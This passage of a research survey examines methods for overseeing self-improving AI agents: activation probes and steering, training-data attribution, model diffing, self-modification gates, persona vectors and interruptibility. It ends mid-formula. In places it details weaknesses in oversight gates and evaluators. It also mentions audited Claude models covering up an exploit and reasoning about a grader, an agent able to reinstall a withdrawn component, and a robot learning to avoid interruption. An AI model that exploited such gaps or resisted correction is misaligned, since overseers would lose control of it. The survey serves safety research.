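Aghzal and colleagues apply most of these methods to one agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model working on live websites. At each step the agent receives a task, a simplified version of the page and a list of available actions, and must choose one. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, although it could have clicked "Shop". Across 300 episodes, 32.6% of its 2,071 actions named an element that wasn't available.

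Software can detect this error by comparing the action with the list, so a probe isn't needed to catch it. The error is a good test case because the right label is always known. The logit lens gave a first hint about the cause. In the later layers, the model's predictions converged on words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore", which suit many websites but not the page it was on.

The researchers trained probes at three points: at the end of the prompt, at the start of the field that identifies the element, and at the start of the element's name. They used 1,433 actions for training and 356 from other episodes for testing. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe had an AUC of 0.80, meaning that it scores a random invented action higher than a random valid one 80% of the time. The probes did better later in the output.

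They then steered the model along the probe's direction, towards valid actions. For each point, the table shows the result from the layer and steering strength that fixed the most invented actions.

| Where they steered | Invented actions that became valid | Valid actions that became invented |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Start of the field for the element | 85.4% | 7.0% |
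| Start of the element's name | 46.3% | 10.1% |

For the best result, the percentages work out to 35 of 41 invented actions fixed and 9 of about 129 valid ones broken. An action counts as "valid" if it is on the list, whether or not it helps with the task.

Such steering is worthwhile only if the agent makes the error often enough. Of 1,000 actions by this agent, 326 would be invented. Steering would fix about 278 of them and break about 47 valid ones, leaving about 95 errors. If an agent invented only 5% of its actions, the same rates would fix 43 and break 67 per 1,000, so errors would increase. At these rates, steering reduces errors only when the agent invents more than about 7.6% of its actions.

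The direction the probe found clearly influences the output, but both the probe and the steering depend on the prompt's format. When the researchers replaced the structured JSON list of actions with a numbered list, the probes became much less accurate, and the same steering fixed 58.1% of invented actions instead of 85.4%. With so few cases, the true drop could be anywhere from about 7 to 48 percentage points. A self-improving agent may rewrite its own prompt format in any revision, which could make the probes and steering less reliable.

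Editing particular components worked much less well. Each transformer layer has attention heads and a feed-forward part, which processes each position by itself. Earlier work had reduced invented facts by strengthening some heads and weakening some feed-forward parts. Of the dozens of combinations the researchers tried here, the best tripled the output of all the heads in layer 22 and halved the output of the feed-forward parts in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of invented actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. When the researchers also strengthened the heads in layer 27, the edit fixed 5.9% and broke 27.6%. Disrupting single components caused errors, but the output was often a meaningless string of characters instead of a plausible search box.

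A sparse autoencoder with 131,072 directions didn't help either. The ten directions that differed most between invented and valid actions mostly promoted words unrelated to the error.

### Assumptions that fail in long runs

Aghzal and colleagues trace these failures to assumptions that work for short, fixed prompts. One is that a few components, or a few places in the input, account for the behaviour. The prompt's list of actions did influence the actions the agent invented. When the researchers disrupted the list's representation, the average probability of the word "Search" fell to 0.33, compared with about 0.68 when they disrupted other parts of the prompt. Restoring the original activations raised it by 0.36, but this worked best in the last layer, where activations almost directly determine the output, so the result is little help in finding where the choice came from. In about half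 of the valid steps, disrupting the list did not change the agent's choice, because the agent had used the same element before and could take the name from its history.

Some agent decisions do have a compact representation. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that a single direction controls whether a model calls a tool, and that it carries over to other tools, subjects and forms of request. The scaffold makes the model more likely to call a tool, but the content of the request can suppress that tendency. One direction may be enough because the decision is yes-or-no. Even in the web agent, one direction in one layer had a large effect, although the researchers couldn't find the components behind it. So an overseer might be able to detect or change a decision without being able to explain how the model made it.

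Many methods also assume that researchers can match two runs that differ in only one respect. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run into another to see which ones change the behaviour. For the web agent, researchers tried to create such pairs by taking the valid action it had chosen off the list, but only 38% of these changes led it to invent an action. One step later, the agent chose the same element in both runs in 28% of cases, and the pages it had reached shared about half their words. The event log of a system like ActiveGraph could provide two runs that are identical up to a choice, which would allow a comparison at that choice but not at the steps that follow.

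Another assumption is that a decision happens at one moment. The probe's AUC of 0.80 suggests that the web agent's error begins to form before the agent writes anything, and Aghzal and colleagues interpret this as a commitment that is already present. A more cautious interpretation is that the probe detects pages that make the error likely, for example because they have no search box. The weaker effect of steering at that point fits this interpretation. Before the agent names an element, it also writes a sentence about what it intends to do, and the later probes may partly depend on that sentence.

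Researchers have begun to build methods for whole runs. *REVEAL* (2026) uses the outcomes of runs and the activations around each event to choose which events to steer at. It also cites work that predicts from an agent's internal states whether an episode will fail, and work that corrects drift where reasoning turns into action.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 writes the proposal and a Claude model writes the code, so a decision involves two models. Someone with full access to Claude's activations could study how it represented the proposal, but not why o1 selected that proposal over the others.

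### No study yet of an agent choosing its own revision

None of these studies examines a model's activations while the model is choosing how to change itself. They cover moves in a game, answers to yes-or-no questions, progress on household tasks and clicks on websites. The two audits of Claude models are the closest, because covering up an exploit resembles removing evidence from a log, but those models weren't revising themselves either. Any claim about what activations can reveal about a self-improvement decision is therefore still a guess based on other kinds of decision.

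An experiment would need an open model in a loop like the one in Hyperagents. Researchers could pause the agent just before it writes a revision, save its activations, and run it 20 times from that point to see how often it adds a tool or edits a prompt. They could then train a probe to predict these choices from the activations, using some lineages for training and others for testing, and compare it with a classifier given only the logs and the reasoning. If the probe did better, steering along its direction would test whether the agent relies on that information when it chooses.

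The main obstacle is probably a shortage of examples. The Darwin Gödel Machine's six public runs contain only 145 revisions that qualified for He's test of directedness, about a tenth of the number of actions used to train the web agent's probes. Researchers could generate more choices by starting many times from the same version of an agent, but those choices would all come from the same code and much the same logs, so a probe trained on them might fail on the next version.

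## Tracing changes made in the model's weights

An agent can also improve by training its model, which Ren and colleagues describe as a slower but more stable way to consolidate what it learns across tasks. Unlike a scaffold edit, though, training leaves no readable diff, and one update may change every weight in the model. Many self-training experiments use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which store the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices:

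ΔW = B × A

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a rank of 64, B and A together contain about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saves memory but doesn't make the numbers easier to interpret.

The same weights also take part in many abilities, so training on one subject can change a model's answers on another.

### What a model writes for itself and what it learns

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training data. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. Ordinary fine-tuning on this text turns the weights θ into θ′, and the updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The model writes several self-edits per passage, and the one that improves the answers most receives a reward. An outer loop then trains the model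 on the rewarded self-edits so that it learns to write more useful ones.

A self-edit can also consist of training settings. In a second experiment, a small model chose how to rotate or flip the examples of a visual puzzle, how fast to learn and how many times to go through the data. The researchers tested it on eight puzzles that they knew it could solve with the right settings. After the outer loop had trained the model, 29 of its 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before.

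People can read everything in a self-edit, but that doesn't tell them what the model will learn from the update. The table shows the percentage of questions about the passages that Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, answered correctly after training on different texts.

| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's own text, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
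| The passage and text by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and SEAL's text | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Although the passages contain the answers, training on them alone barely helped the model answer the questions. Even after training on SEAL's text, the model got more than half of them wrong. GPT-4.1's text was clearly better than the untrained model's text when training on single passages, but not when training on 200 together. Nobody could have predicted this difference by reading the texts.

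Damage is even harder to find in the training text, because a self-edit can weaken what the model remembers of an earlier passage without mentioning that passage. When the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined.

Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, let a newer model, Qwen3-8B, also write the instructions for its self-edits, called templates, and choose the main training settings. In one version it could consult an archive of its best and worst templates. The first template tested with the archive set the learning rate too high, which an experienced reader could have spotted in advance, and accuracy was 4.4%. Two rounds later accuracy reached 45.1%, still below the 50.3% that a human-written template had achieved at the start.

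A template written by people asked the model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways. Its wording and settings never changed, but accuracy with it fell from 50.3% to 40.7% over four rounds of self-training. The training had changed the model, and its rewrites had become shorter. Someone checking only the template and settings would miss this. Cheong and colleagues suspect that shorter rewrites preserved fewer of the facts, but they didn't test this separately.

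### Models that set their own exercises

In self-play, one copy of a model writes problems and another learns to solve them. The main 2026 systems differ in how much of the training data people can read and in what checks the answers. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a model writes simpler versions of problems it couldn't solve, and the Lean 4 compiler, a program that checks formal proofs, verifies the solutions. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a model starts with only topic names and writes both the problems and candidate answers, and the student's attempts determine which problems stay in the training set. The training data is least readable in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), where a generator writes small programs and the learner trains on the byte sequences they output.

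The easiest of these systems to follow is DiagEvo, which Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, built around a written memory of mistakes. A separate model compares a failed solution with one that reached the majority answer, and describes the first point where the reasoning differs. The memory counts how often each cause recurs. When the system writes a targeted problem, it picks cause e with probability

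p(e) = failures from e / failures from all active causes.

If 12 of 100 recorded failures come from missing domain checks, about 12% of the targeted problems will be practice in domain checks. Untargeted problems come from free exploration, and their share shrinks as more failures are recorded.

In one logged case, a solution to a logarithm equation kept a root that the original equation doesn't allow. The diagnosis was a missing domain check, and the system wrote new problems to practise it. Before this practice, the model accepted both 3 and −2 as solutions to √(x + 6) = x. Later it tested both values in the original equation and rejected −2. Its average agreement with itself on such problems rose from 48.2% to 75.0%, so the system marked the cause as "Mastered" and stopped targeting it.

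The record shows why the model practised domain checks, but not whether that practice fixed the mistake, because the model trained on many other problems in the same rounds. The evidence that the memory as a whole helped is better. Qwen3-8B averaged 72.3% on five mathematics benchmarks with the memory, compared with 69.5% when it practised only freely chosen problems.

The label "Mastered" can also mislead, because it measures agreement among the model's answers, and the model can consistently give the same wrong answer. Wei and colleagues had people verify the answers to 200 problems per round. In a version without the memory or the stricter filter for unclear answers, the majority answer was right for 83% of the problems in round 1 and 65% in round 5, though the later problems may have been harder. The full system's majority answer was right for 75% of the same round-5 problems. In a 2026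 review of self-improving systems, Wen cites a study that found that self-play collapses by default when either the selection of training data or the link between reward and reality fails.

### Which training examples produced a behaviour

Training-data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the training examples behind it. The most direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the two versions, but this takes a new training run for every example. Influence functions, a statistical method from the 1970s, estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining.

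Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a training example z on an output z′ as

influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The loss L is high when the model gives a text a low probability. The gradient ∇L is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The Hessian H describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, averaged over the training set. The formula estimates how the trained weights would shift if z counted slightly less in training, and how that shift would change the loss on z′. With this sign convention, a positive score means that removing z would make the output less likely. In a model with one weight, gradients of 2 and 3 and a Hessian of 6 give an influence of 2 × 3 / 6 = 1. With 1,000 training examples, removing z would then raise the loss on z′ by about 0.001.

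For 8 billion weights, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so no one can compute it in full. A common approximation, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of H with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this takes about 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion. Cruder methods leave H out and compare the two gradients directly.

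The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) describes ordinary influence functions as comparatively inaccurate in models with very many weights and proposes a corrected version.

Checking the estimates takes a lot of computing. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the true effect of removing 50 examples from the training data of a small GPT-2 model. Including repeats with 50 random seeds to average out chance, this took 2,550 training runs. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a test that needs less computing. It uses 100 models, each trained on half of the data, and measures how well the summed influence scores rank these models by their loss on a given text.

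Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. For a fact supported by N documents, they measured what share of those documents were among the N that an attribution method scored highest. With one document per fact, EK-FAC, a refined form of K-FAC, found 70%, and TRAK found about 90%. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, EK-FAC's share fell to 45% and TRAK's to less than 10%. The drop matters for SEAL, which teaches a model a passage by restating its content in many ways.

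Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging. The evidence for a fact usually lies in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document dilutes it. The usual loss also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently, because the gradient for a token with probability p contains the factor 1 − p, which is only 0.01 when p is 0.99. Using a loss without this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Self-written text may need this correction more than most, since a model tends to assign high probability to its own wording. But the corrected score doesn't distinguish tokens that training made predictable from tokens that the model would have predicted anyway.

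Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on what models learn from ordinary text. They trained one model on a full collection and another on the same collection with some text removed, such as the sentences that show a certain grammatical pattern. If only the first model learned the pattern, the removed sentences should have high influence scores. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the pattern or fact being tested. In earlier work they cite, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30% to 55% of cases.

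An overseer of a system like SEAL could avoid the approximation for a single update by retraining the model without each sentence in turn. Training and testing one copy takes 30 to 45 seconds, so doing this for 20 sentences would take 10 to 15 minutes. Repeating it with ten random seeds would take about two hours.

### When the agent's behaviour becomes its training data

Reinforcement learning makes attribution harder because the agent's earlier training data shapes the weights it uses to produce later data. If one self-edit were removed from round 1 of SEAL, the model would start round 2 with slightly different weights and write different text. Influence functions miss this effect because they hold the other training data fixed. To measure it, researchers would have to rerun training from round 1 several times with the self-edit and several times without it. One SEAL round tests 250 self-edits,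 which takes two to three hours if they run one at a time, so these reruns are feasible for a small experiment.

The record also has to include rewards. In SEAL, the contribution of a self-edit SE for passage C to the outer update is proportional to

r × ∇ log p(SE | C),

where r is the reward, so self-edits with a reward of 0 have no direct effect. DiagEvo gives −1 to answers that disagree with the majority, which makes them less likely in future. An attempt can therefore shape the agent even though the agent learned to avoid it, and a log of accepted answers alone would leave it out. Zweiger and colleagues add that a reward belongs to the version that earned it. The same self-edit may help one version and do nothing for the next, so the log must record which weights each reward came from.

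Small preferences can grow in such a loop. Suppose a model writes two styles of self-edit equally often, and selection keeps 55% of one style and 45% of the other. If each new version reproduces the mix it trained on, the favoured style makes up 55% of self-edits after one round and 88% after ten. Something similar may have happened to Cheong and colleagues' templates. In the version with the archive, the average similarity of the five templates in a round rose from 0.81 to 0.98 over four rounds, where 1 means identical. The version without an archive converged on metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes.

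Pope gives a more worrying example in a research agenda on AI systems that improve their successors. A model with a slight bias against a group removes "factually implausible" texts from its training data, and it more often judges favourable texts about that group implausible. Its successor then learns from more hostile data and filters more harshly.

Repeating the same tests after every round can reveal only the kinds of drift that someone thought to test for. Pope therefore proposes collecting outputs from the model before and after training, grouping them by meaning and having another model label the groups. If 90% of the texts in a group labelled "positive statements about geese" come from the newer model, training has probably made its outputs more positive about geese. The method still depends on having prompts that could lead the model to mention geese.

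Tools that read activations can help show when a model changed, for example when Claude Opus 4.8 began to reason about a grader. With copies of the weights saved at regular intervals, researchers could find the stretch of training in which signs of the change first appeared and examine the data from that stretch.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Model diffing compares the internals of two versions of a model. One approach trains a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, to find features that only one of the versions has. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use a simpler method. They give both versions the same 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and subtract the activations:

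δ = h(after training) − h(before training)

They average δ over the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. To interpret the result, they convert it into a ranked list of words and steer the trained model along δ while it answers ordinary prompts. One of their models had learned to give risky financial advice. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling risk and high-growth stocks.

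The method was tested on 33 models with known training goals, such as believing false facts about baking or hiding a secret word. GPT-5 had to describe each model's training from the word lists and steered answers produced by the activation comparison, and it could put five prompts to each model and its predecessor. It identified the broad goal for 91% of the models, but for only 39% without the comparison, even with 50 prompts. It gave a largely complete description for 30% of the models with the comparison and 1% without it.

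These results probably overstate how well diffing would work on ordinary training. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every training text in such an experiment shares a theme, so the model learns to represent that theme even when it reads about something else. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, GPT-5 no longer reliably recovered even the broad goal. Adding a tenth as much unrelated text weakened the traces considerably. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left few or no traces.

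By this reasoning, diffing should work better on a SEAL update about a single passage than on a round of DiagEvo's varied problems, though neither has been tested this way. Precautions against forgetting could also make diffing harder. Pope cites a study in which models kept almost all of their earlier abilities when 1% of the training data came from earlier tasks. Nobody knows whether such a small share would also hide the traces, but larger shares probably would.

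An overseer also has to choose which versions to compare. When Minder and colleagues compared a narrowly trained chat model with the base model from before its chat training, the narrow training still dominated the difference. Comparing version 40 of an agent with version 1 might therefore reveal mostly the latest narrow update, so comparing each version with the one it was built from would be safer.

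### Number lists and a love of cats

One of the 33 models developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. Researchers call this subliminal learning. An agent that writes its own training data could pass on a preference in the same way if the preference subtly affects which numbers it writes.

Someone who screened this data before training would have found nothing about animals to remove. A test of how well the model continues number lists wouldn't have revealed the preference either. Influence functions can be used only after training, once someone has an output to explain. If they traced an answer about cats to a list of numbers, an investigator could easily dismiss the result as an error. Pope's method could have found the preference after training if some of the prompts gave the model a reason to mention animals.

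Model diffing did find the love of cats, directly after training and without any questions about animals. "Cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the top ten words listed from the activation difference, and in the steered model's text the barista's coffee became a "cozy cat coffee". GPT-5 identified the love of cats from this material alone. However, this is only one model, and Minder and colleagues didn't report whether the trace would survive if other data were mixed in with the numbers.

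Reading the training data can also reveal problems that are hard to detect from activation differences. Six of the 33 models had trained on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance. This made them behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. A person reading the data would have noticed the bad advice before training, though they might not have expected it to affect other subjects. GPT-5, using the activation differences alone, reliably detected the bad training data or the odd behaviour in only three of the six.

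## Ways to intervene in a self-improvement decision

A coding agent's tests keep timing out because of a network fault, and the agent responds by proposing a rule that later runs should skip any test that takes longer than a minute. Someone who notices the mistake could intervene at any of six points.

| Where people act | What they could do here | What they need to know first | What can go wrong |
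|---|---|---|---|
| Goal or evidence | Show the agent the network fault | The real cause | A false lead produces another bad rule |
| Proposed change | Ask for a rewrite that keeps the security tests | What the rule would break | The rewrite protects only what people thought to check |
| Adoption | Reject the rule if it fails on replayed tasks | Which behaviour deserves protection | Harm outside those tasks gets through |
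| Running model | Steer it away from skipping tests | A direction in the activations that affects this choice | Other behaviour changes too |
| Training | Keep the tendency out of the weights | Which trait to prevent | A trait that nobody named gets through |
| Existing change | Withdraw the rule | When it took effect and what depends on it | Notes and results from runs that skipped tests remain |

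Tracing a decision is more useful for correcting the agent's evidence than for running a gate. A gate can reject the rule using only test results that show it does harm, but people who want to correct the evidence behind the rule need to know what caused the timeouts and how the agent interpreted them.

Good evidence can help an agent improve itself. The tool-using agent in He's study repaired far more failures when its editor knew which helper function was faulty. When the source of a failure is unknown, grafting could help locate it, though it identified the wrong step in most runs.

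### A gate that the agent can't edit

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for agents that write their own rules. The model's weights stay fixed. The agent proposes rules in a workspace, and a separate program selects which ones to keep. The agent can't edit the evaluator, the gate, the stored test cases or the record of adopted rules.

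The evaluator scores each turn of a task from 0 to 1. It reports a stall if the score has not risen by at least 0.02 in ten turns and has never reached 0.5. It reports a regression if the score falls more than 0.15 below its peak. If a more detailed check confirms a fault, such as a wrong tool call, the harness saves the session as a failure case and posts a notice. The agent reads the notice and writes a rule, which applies provisionally while the gate tests it.

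The gate then replays up to three failure cases and up to two protected cases, which are earlier sessions that scored well on at least one measure. If Δ is the score with the rule minus the original score, the rule passes when

Δ ≥ 0.05 for the target measure on at least one failure case, and

Δ > −0.05 for every measure on every replayed case.

The gate would reject the rule about slow tests if the rule raised task completion by 0.30 in a session that had timed out but lowered tool-call correctness from 0.90 to 0.80 in a protected session.

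When the harness can't replay sessions, it uses a forward trial. It adopts the rule if, over the next three sessions, the failure stops or its rate falls by at least five percentage points. This trial has no protected cases, so it can't detect whether the rule causes damage elsewhere. If the failure has no history, the harness assumes it used to happen every time, which makes the trial easier to pass.

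Tayebati and colleagues ran two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models with and without the harness on four sets of tasks, which covered everyday apps, the command line, and customer service for an airline and a shop. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate adopted 1,244. Replay decided 803 of the verdicts, with 420 adoptions and 383 rejections. Of those 383 rejected rules, 211 helped with the failure that had prompted them but made something else worse. These 211 were a third of the 631 rules that helped with their own failure, and a check of that failure alone would have let them all through.

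The true share could be higher, because two protected cases will miss a lot of damage. It could also be lower, because agents' scores vary by chance. The researchers didn't measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict. Five sessions scored on four measures give 20 comparisons. If each had an independent 2% chance of dropping by 0.05 through random variation, the gate would reject 33% of harmless rules (1 − 0.98²⁰).

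The forward trial is a bigger weakness. According to the published totals, 824 of the 1,244 adopted rules passed without a replay verdict. The gate rejected nothing in the four command-line runs, where replay would have required rebuilding the whole task environment.

Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but only two differences were statistically significant. In the largest comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra's score on 166 app tasks rose from 0.701 to 0.723. It is unclear whether the gate caused these gains, because no run adopted the same kind of rules without testing them. The notices or the agents' extra turns may have helped instead. The harness cost 1.72 times as much as the plain agent and took between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

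Rules that pass individually can still do harm together. On the app tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna with the harness led the plain agent by 0.017 in the first quarter of the run and trailed it by 0.016 in the last, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted each other or crowded the model's input. The harness also replays all stored cases under all active rules, but this check looks for drops of at least 0.05 on single cases, so it can miss a small decline spread over many tasks. Terra went from 10 rules to 47 and kept its lead, so accumulation isn't always harmful.

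The gate also depends on its evaluator. During development, the judge models marked agents down for using the harness's own tools, faulting those calls in 14% of the sampled explanations. Clearer instructions cut this to 0.17%. Someone had to read the judges' explanations to find the problem, and the agents' rules couldn't have fixed it.

### Repairing a revision instead of rejecting it

*Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents* (Liu, Chen and Wang, 2026) lets the model try to repair a rejected rule, because the rule may contain something useful. The agent has a single written skill that it revises as it moves between kinds of work, so a revision that helps with function calls might make its advice about spreadsheets worse.

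The idea comes from a method for training weights. If g is the update that the new task calls for, and the columns of U are the directions in the weights that most affect earlier answers, the method uses

g′ = g − UUᵀg.

This removes the part of the update that would change those answers and keeps the rest. Nobody can subtract one written instruction from another in this way, so Liu and colleagues test the behaviour instead. The model writes a revision without restrictions. The system then uses another prompt to predict which earlier abilities are at risk, and tests the one that looks most at risk or most uncertain, plus a random one that looks safe. The revision must improve performance on the current tasks without a net loss on the earlier ones. If the revision fails, the model sees what it improved and what it broke, and rewrites the skill once. If the rewrite also fails, the system keeps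 the old skill.

GPT-5.4 worked through 40 tasks from each of four benchmarks in turn. It then used the final skill on 80 new tasks per benchmark, and the table shows the percentage it solved. SkillOpt is an existing method that tests revisions only on current tasks.

| Method | Spreadsheets | Web questions | Function calls | Documents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 78.75 | 73.75 | 45.00 | 90.00 | 71.88 |
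| SkillOpt | 73.75 | 77.50 | 52.50 | 88.75 | 73.13 |
| Semantic projection, one rewrite | 73.75 | 76.25 | 65.00 | 95.00 | 77.50 |
| The same without tests of earlier abilities | 75.00 | 73.75 | 50.00 | 95.00 | 73.44 |
| Up to two rewrites | 76.25 | 73.75 | 50.00 | 92.50 | 73.13 |
| Up to five rewrites | 71.25 | 73.75 | 46.25 | 90.00 | 70.31 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that testing earlier abilities produced the advantage, because the average fell by four points without those tests, but that drop may be due to chance. The averages in the last two rows were four and seven points lower, even though the extra rewrites never led to an accepted revision and so shouldn't have affected the skill. Most likely, separate runs differ by that much anyway. The study also used mainly one order of tasks.

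Compared with the Self-Healing Harness, this method gives a useful revision another chance to be accepted, but it also reveals more to the model about the tests it has to pass.

### Steering the model while it runs

An overseer could also try to change the choice by steering the agent's activations. Steering the web agent fixed most of its invented actions but also spoiled some valid ones. To steer a self-improvement decision, an overseer would first need a direction in the activations that affects it, and no study has yet looked for one.

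A written instruction might work as well as steering, even when the steering direction is right. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering methods with prompting. On both models tested, any steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also had more side effects overall. Stronger steering generally increased both the effect and the damage. Prompting is therefore the sensible first attempt, though steering may still be worth trying when an agent ignores instructions.

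Side effects are also hard to predict from the steering directions. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models. The similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of these effects. For some pairs, strengthening behaviour A also strengthened B, but strengthening B weakened A. The paper offers a way to rank likely side effects, which could help an overseer decide what to test before steering an agent.

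### Keeping a trait out of the weights

If the agent trains its own model, people can intervene while the weights change. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a tool for this, persona vectors, in 2025. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers start from a plain description of a trait, such as flattery, and find its vector as they would a steering direction, by comparing answers that show the trait with answers that don't. They can then monitor a model by measuring how far its activations lie along the vector. The same measurement can screen training data, because examples that lie unusually far along the vector may teach the model the trait. An overseer could check an agent's self-written data this way before each update.

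The vector can also prevent the trait from developing during training. To do this, researchers add v to the activations, even though this makes the model more flattering while it learns. Suppose the training answers lie three units along v, while the model's own answers lie one unit along it. Ordinary training would adjust the weights to close this gap. If the researchers add two units of v, the activations already match the data in this respect, so training tends to change the weights less. After training, the researchers stop adding v, and ideally the model is no more flattering than it was before training.

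Chen and Arditi favoured steering during training over steering afterwards because it preserved the model's abilities better. But *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that they didn't test whether the model still refused harmful requests. Other studies had found that steering a running model towards one behaviour can weaken its refusals, even when the steering works as intended.

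Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues also introduced in 2025, removes a direction instead of adding one. If u is a direction of length 1 that represents an unwanted concept, each activation becomes

h′ = h − (h·u)u.

Ablating a concept during fine-tuning prevents the model from using it to predict the training data, so the model has to learn another way to fit them. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) applies this to models that make predictions from medical text. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts, and a language model describes each one and judges whether it is relevant to the task or incidental, such as boilerplate. Researchers can then ablate the irrelevant concepts during fine-tuning. But if the language model mislabels a real symptom as boilerplate, the method removes information needed for the prediction.

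Both methods require someone to recognise the unwanted trait or concept. For example, nobody would have prepared a vector for a love of cats before training a model on lists of numbers. But someone could compare the model before and after a trial update, find the unexpected direction, and repeat the update with that direction ablated. This would work only if the comparison revealed the trait, which is less likely when the training data are varied.

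Later training can also undo much of an intervention's effect. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) tested this by writing steering directly into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. An edit that suppressed refusals lost an average of 69% of its effect after further training on example answers, but only 2% after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In both cases, training reversed an average of only 0.4% of the edit itself, so the models had recovered the old behaviour in some other way. Checking that an edit is still in the weights therefore doesn't show that it still works.

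### What remains after a withdrawal

Organon, the research agent that rewrites its own search, has software that makes revisions easy to remove. When the agent activates a new component p, the software changes the active configuration Γ and records a matching undo step:

activate p: Γ → Γ′

undo p: Γ′ → a configuration equivalent to Γ

The equivalence holds only if everything else in the configuration has stayed the same. If the component was a new rule for choosing parents, for example, undoing it restores the previous rule. Undoing a component doesn't change the programs found in the meantime, their scores and parent links, the workers' findings or the agent's memory, and it doesn't restore the attempts the agent has used up.

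Ahmed and colleagues report that the agent explicitly withdrew or reversed a revision in 12 of its 21 runs. On one contest task, it moved some work to a different language model, then went back to the original after ten candidates brought no gain and a batch took 45 minutes instead of 20. On another, it raised the number of parallel workers from five to eight, measured fewer candidates per minute, and returned to five. On a task about the cost of moving data between cloud providers, it restored an earlier version of a component but kept the later programs and diagnostic tools.

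The agent chose all of these withdrawals itself, so they don't test what happens when a person overrules it. If a person withdrew a component, Organon could write an equivalent one and install it in the next batch, and its memory would still contain the diagnosis that led to the first. To make the withdrawal last, the person would also have to block the replacement or correct the diagnosis.

Keeping the results of a withdrawn revision is useful if the revision was merely slow, but risky if it distorted what the agent learned. Suppose a faulty rule for choosing parents was active for 20 candidates. Restoring the old rule corrects how the agent chooses the next parent, but the agent still chooses from a population that the faulty rule helped to create. The agent may also have used those 20 candidates to write notes about which ideas work. Even a rule that the Self-Healing Harness rejects has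 already influenced the sessions in which it was tested.

Weights have the same problem. If an agent stores two successive updates as separate adapters, someone can subtract the first one exactly:

θ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ − ΔW₁ = θ + ΔW₂

But if the model wrote the training data for the second update after the first update had changed the model, ΔW₂ may still carry the first update's influence. Removing that influence too would mean going back to θ and repeating the second update with new data. For scaffold edits, a replayable log would allow a similar restart from just before the change. Either restart would also erase anything unrelated to the fault that the agent had learned since.

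### Whether an agent learns from being stopped

An intervention can teach an agent something unintended. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem in agents that learn from rewards. In its example, a warehouse robot earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. The robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

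Their solution starts by treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour instead of as part of the task. Let π(a|h) be the probability that the agent chooses action a after history h, and let π_INT be the behaviour that an interruption imposes, such as stopping. I(h) gives the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. The agent acts according to

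θI(h) × π_INT(a|h) + (1 − θI(h)) × π(a|h).

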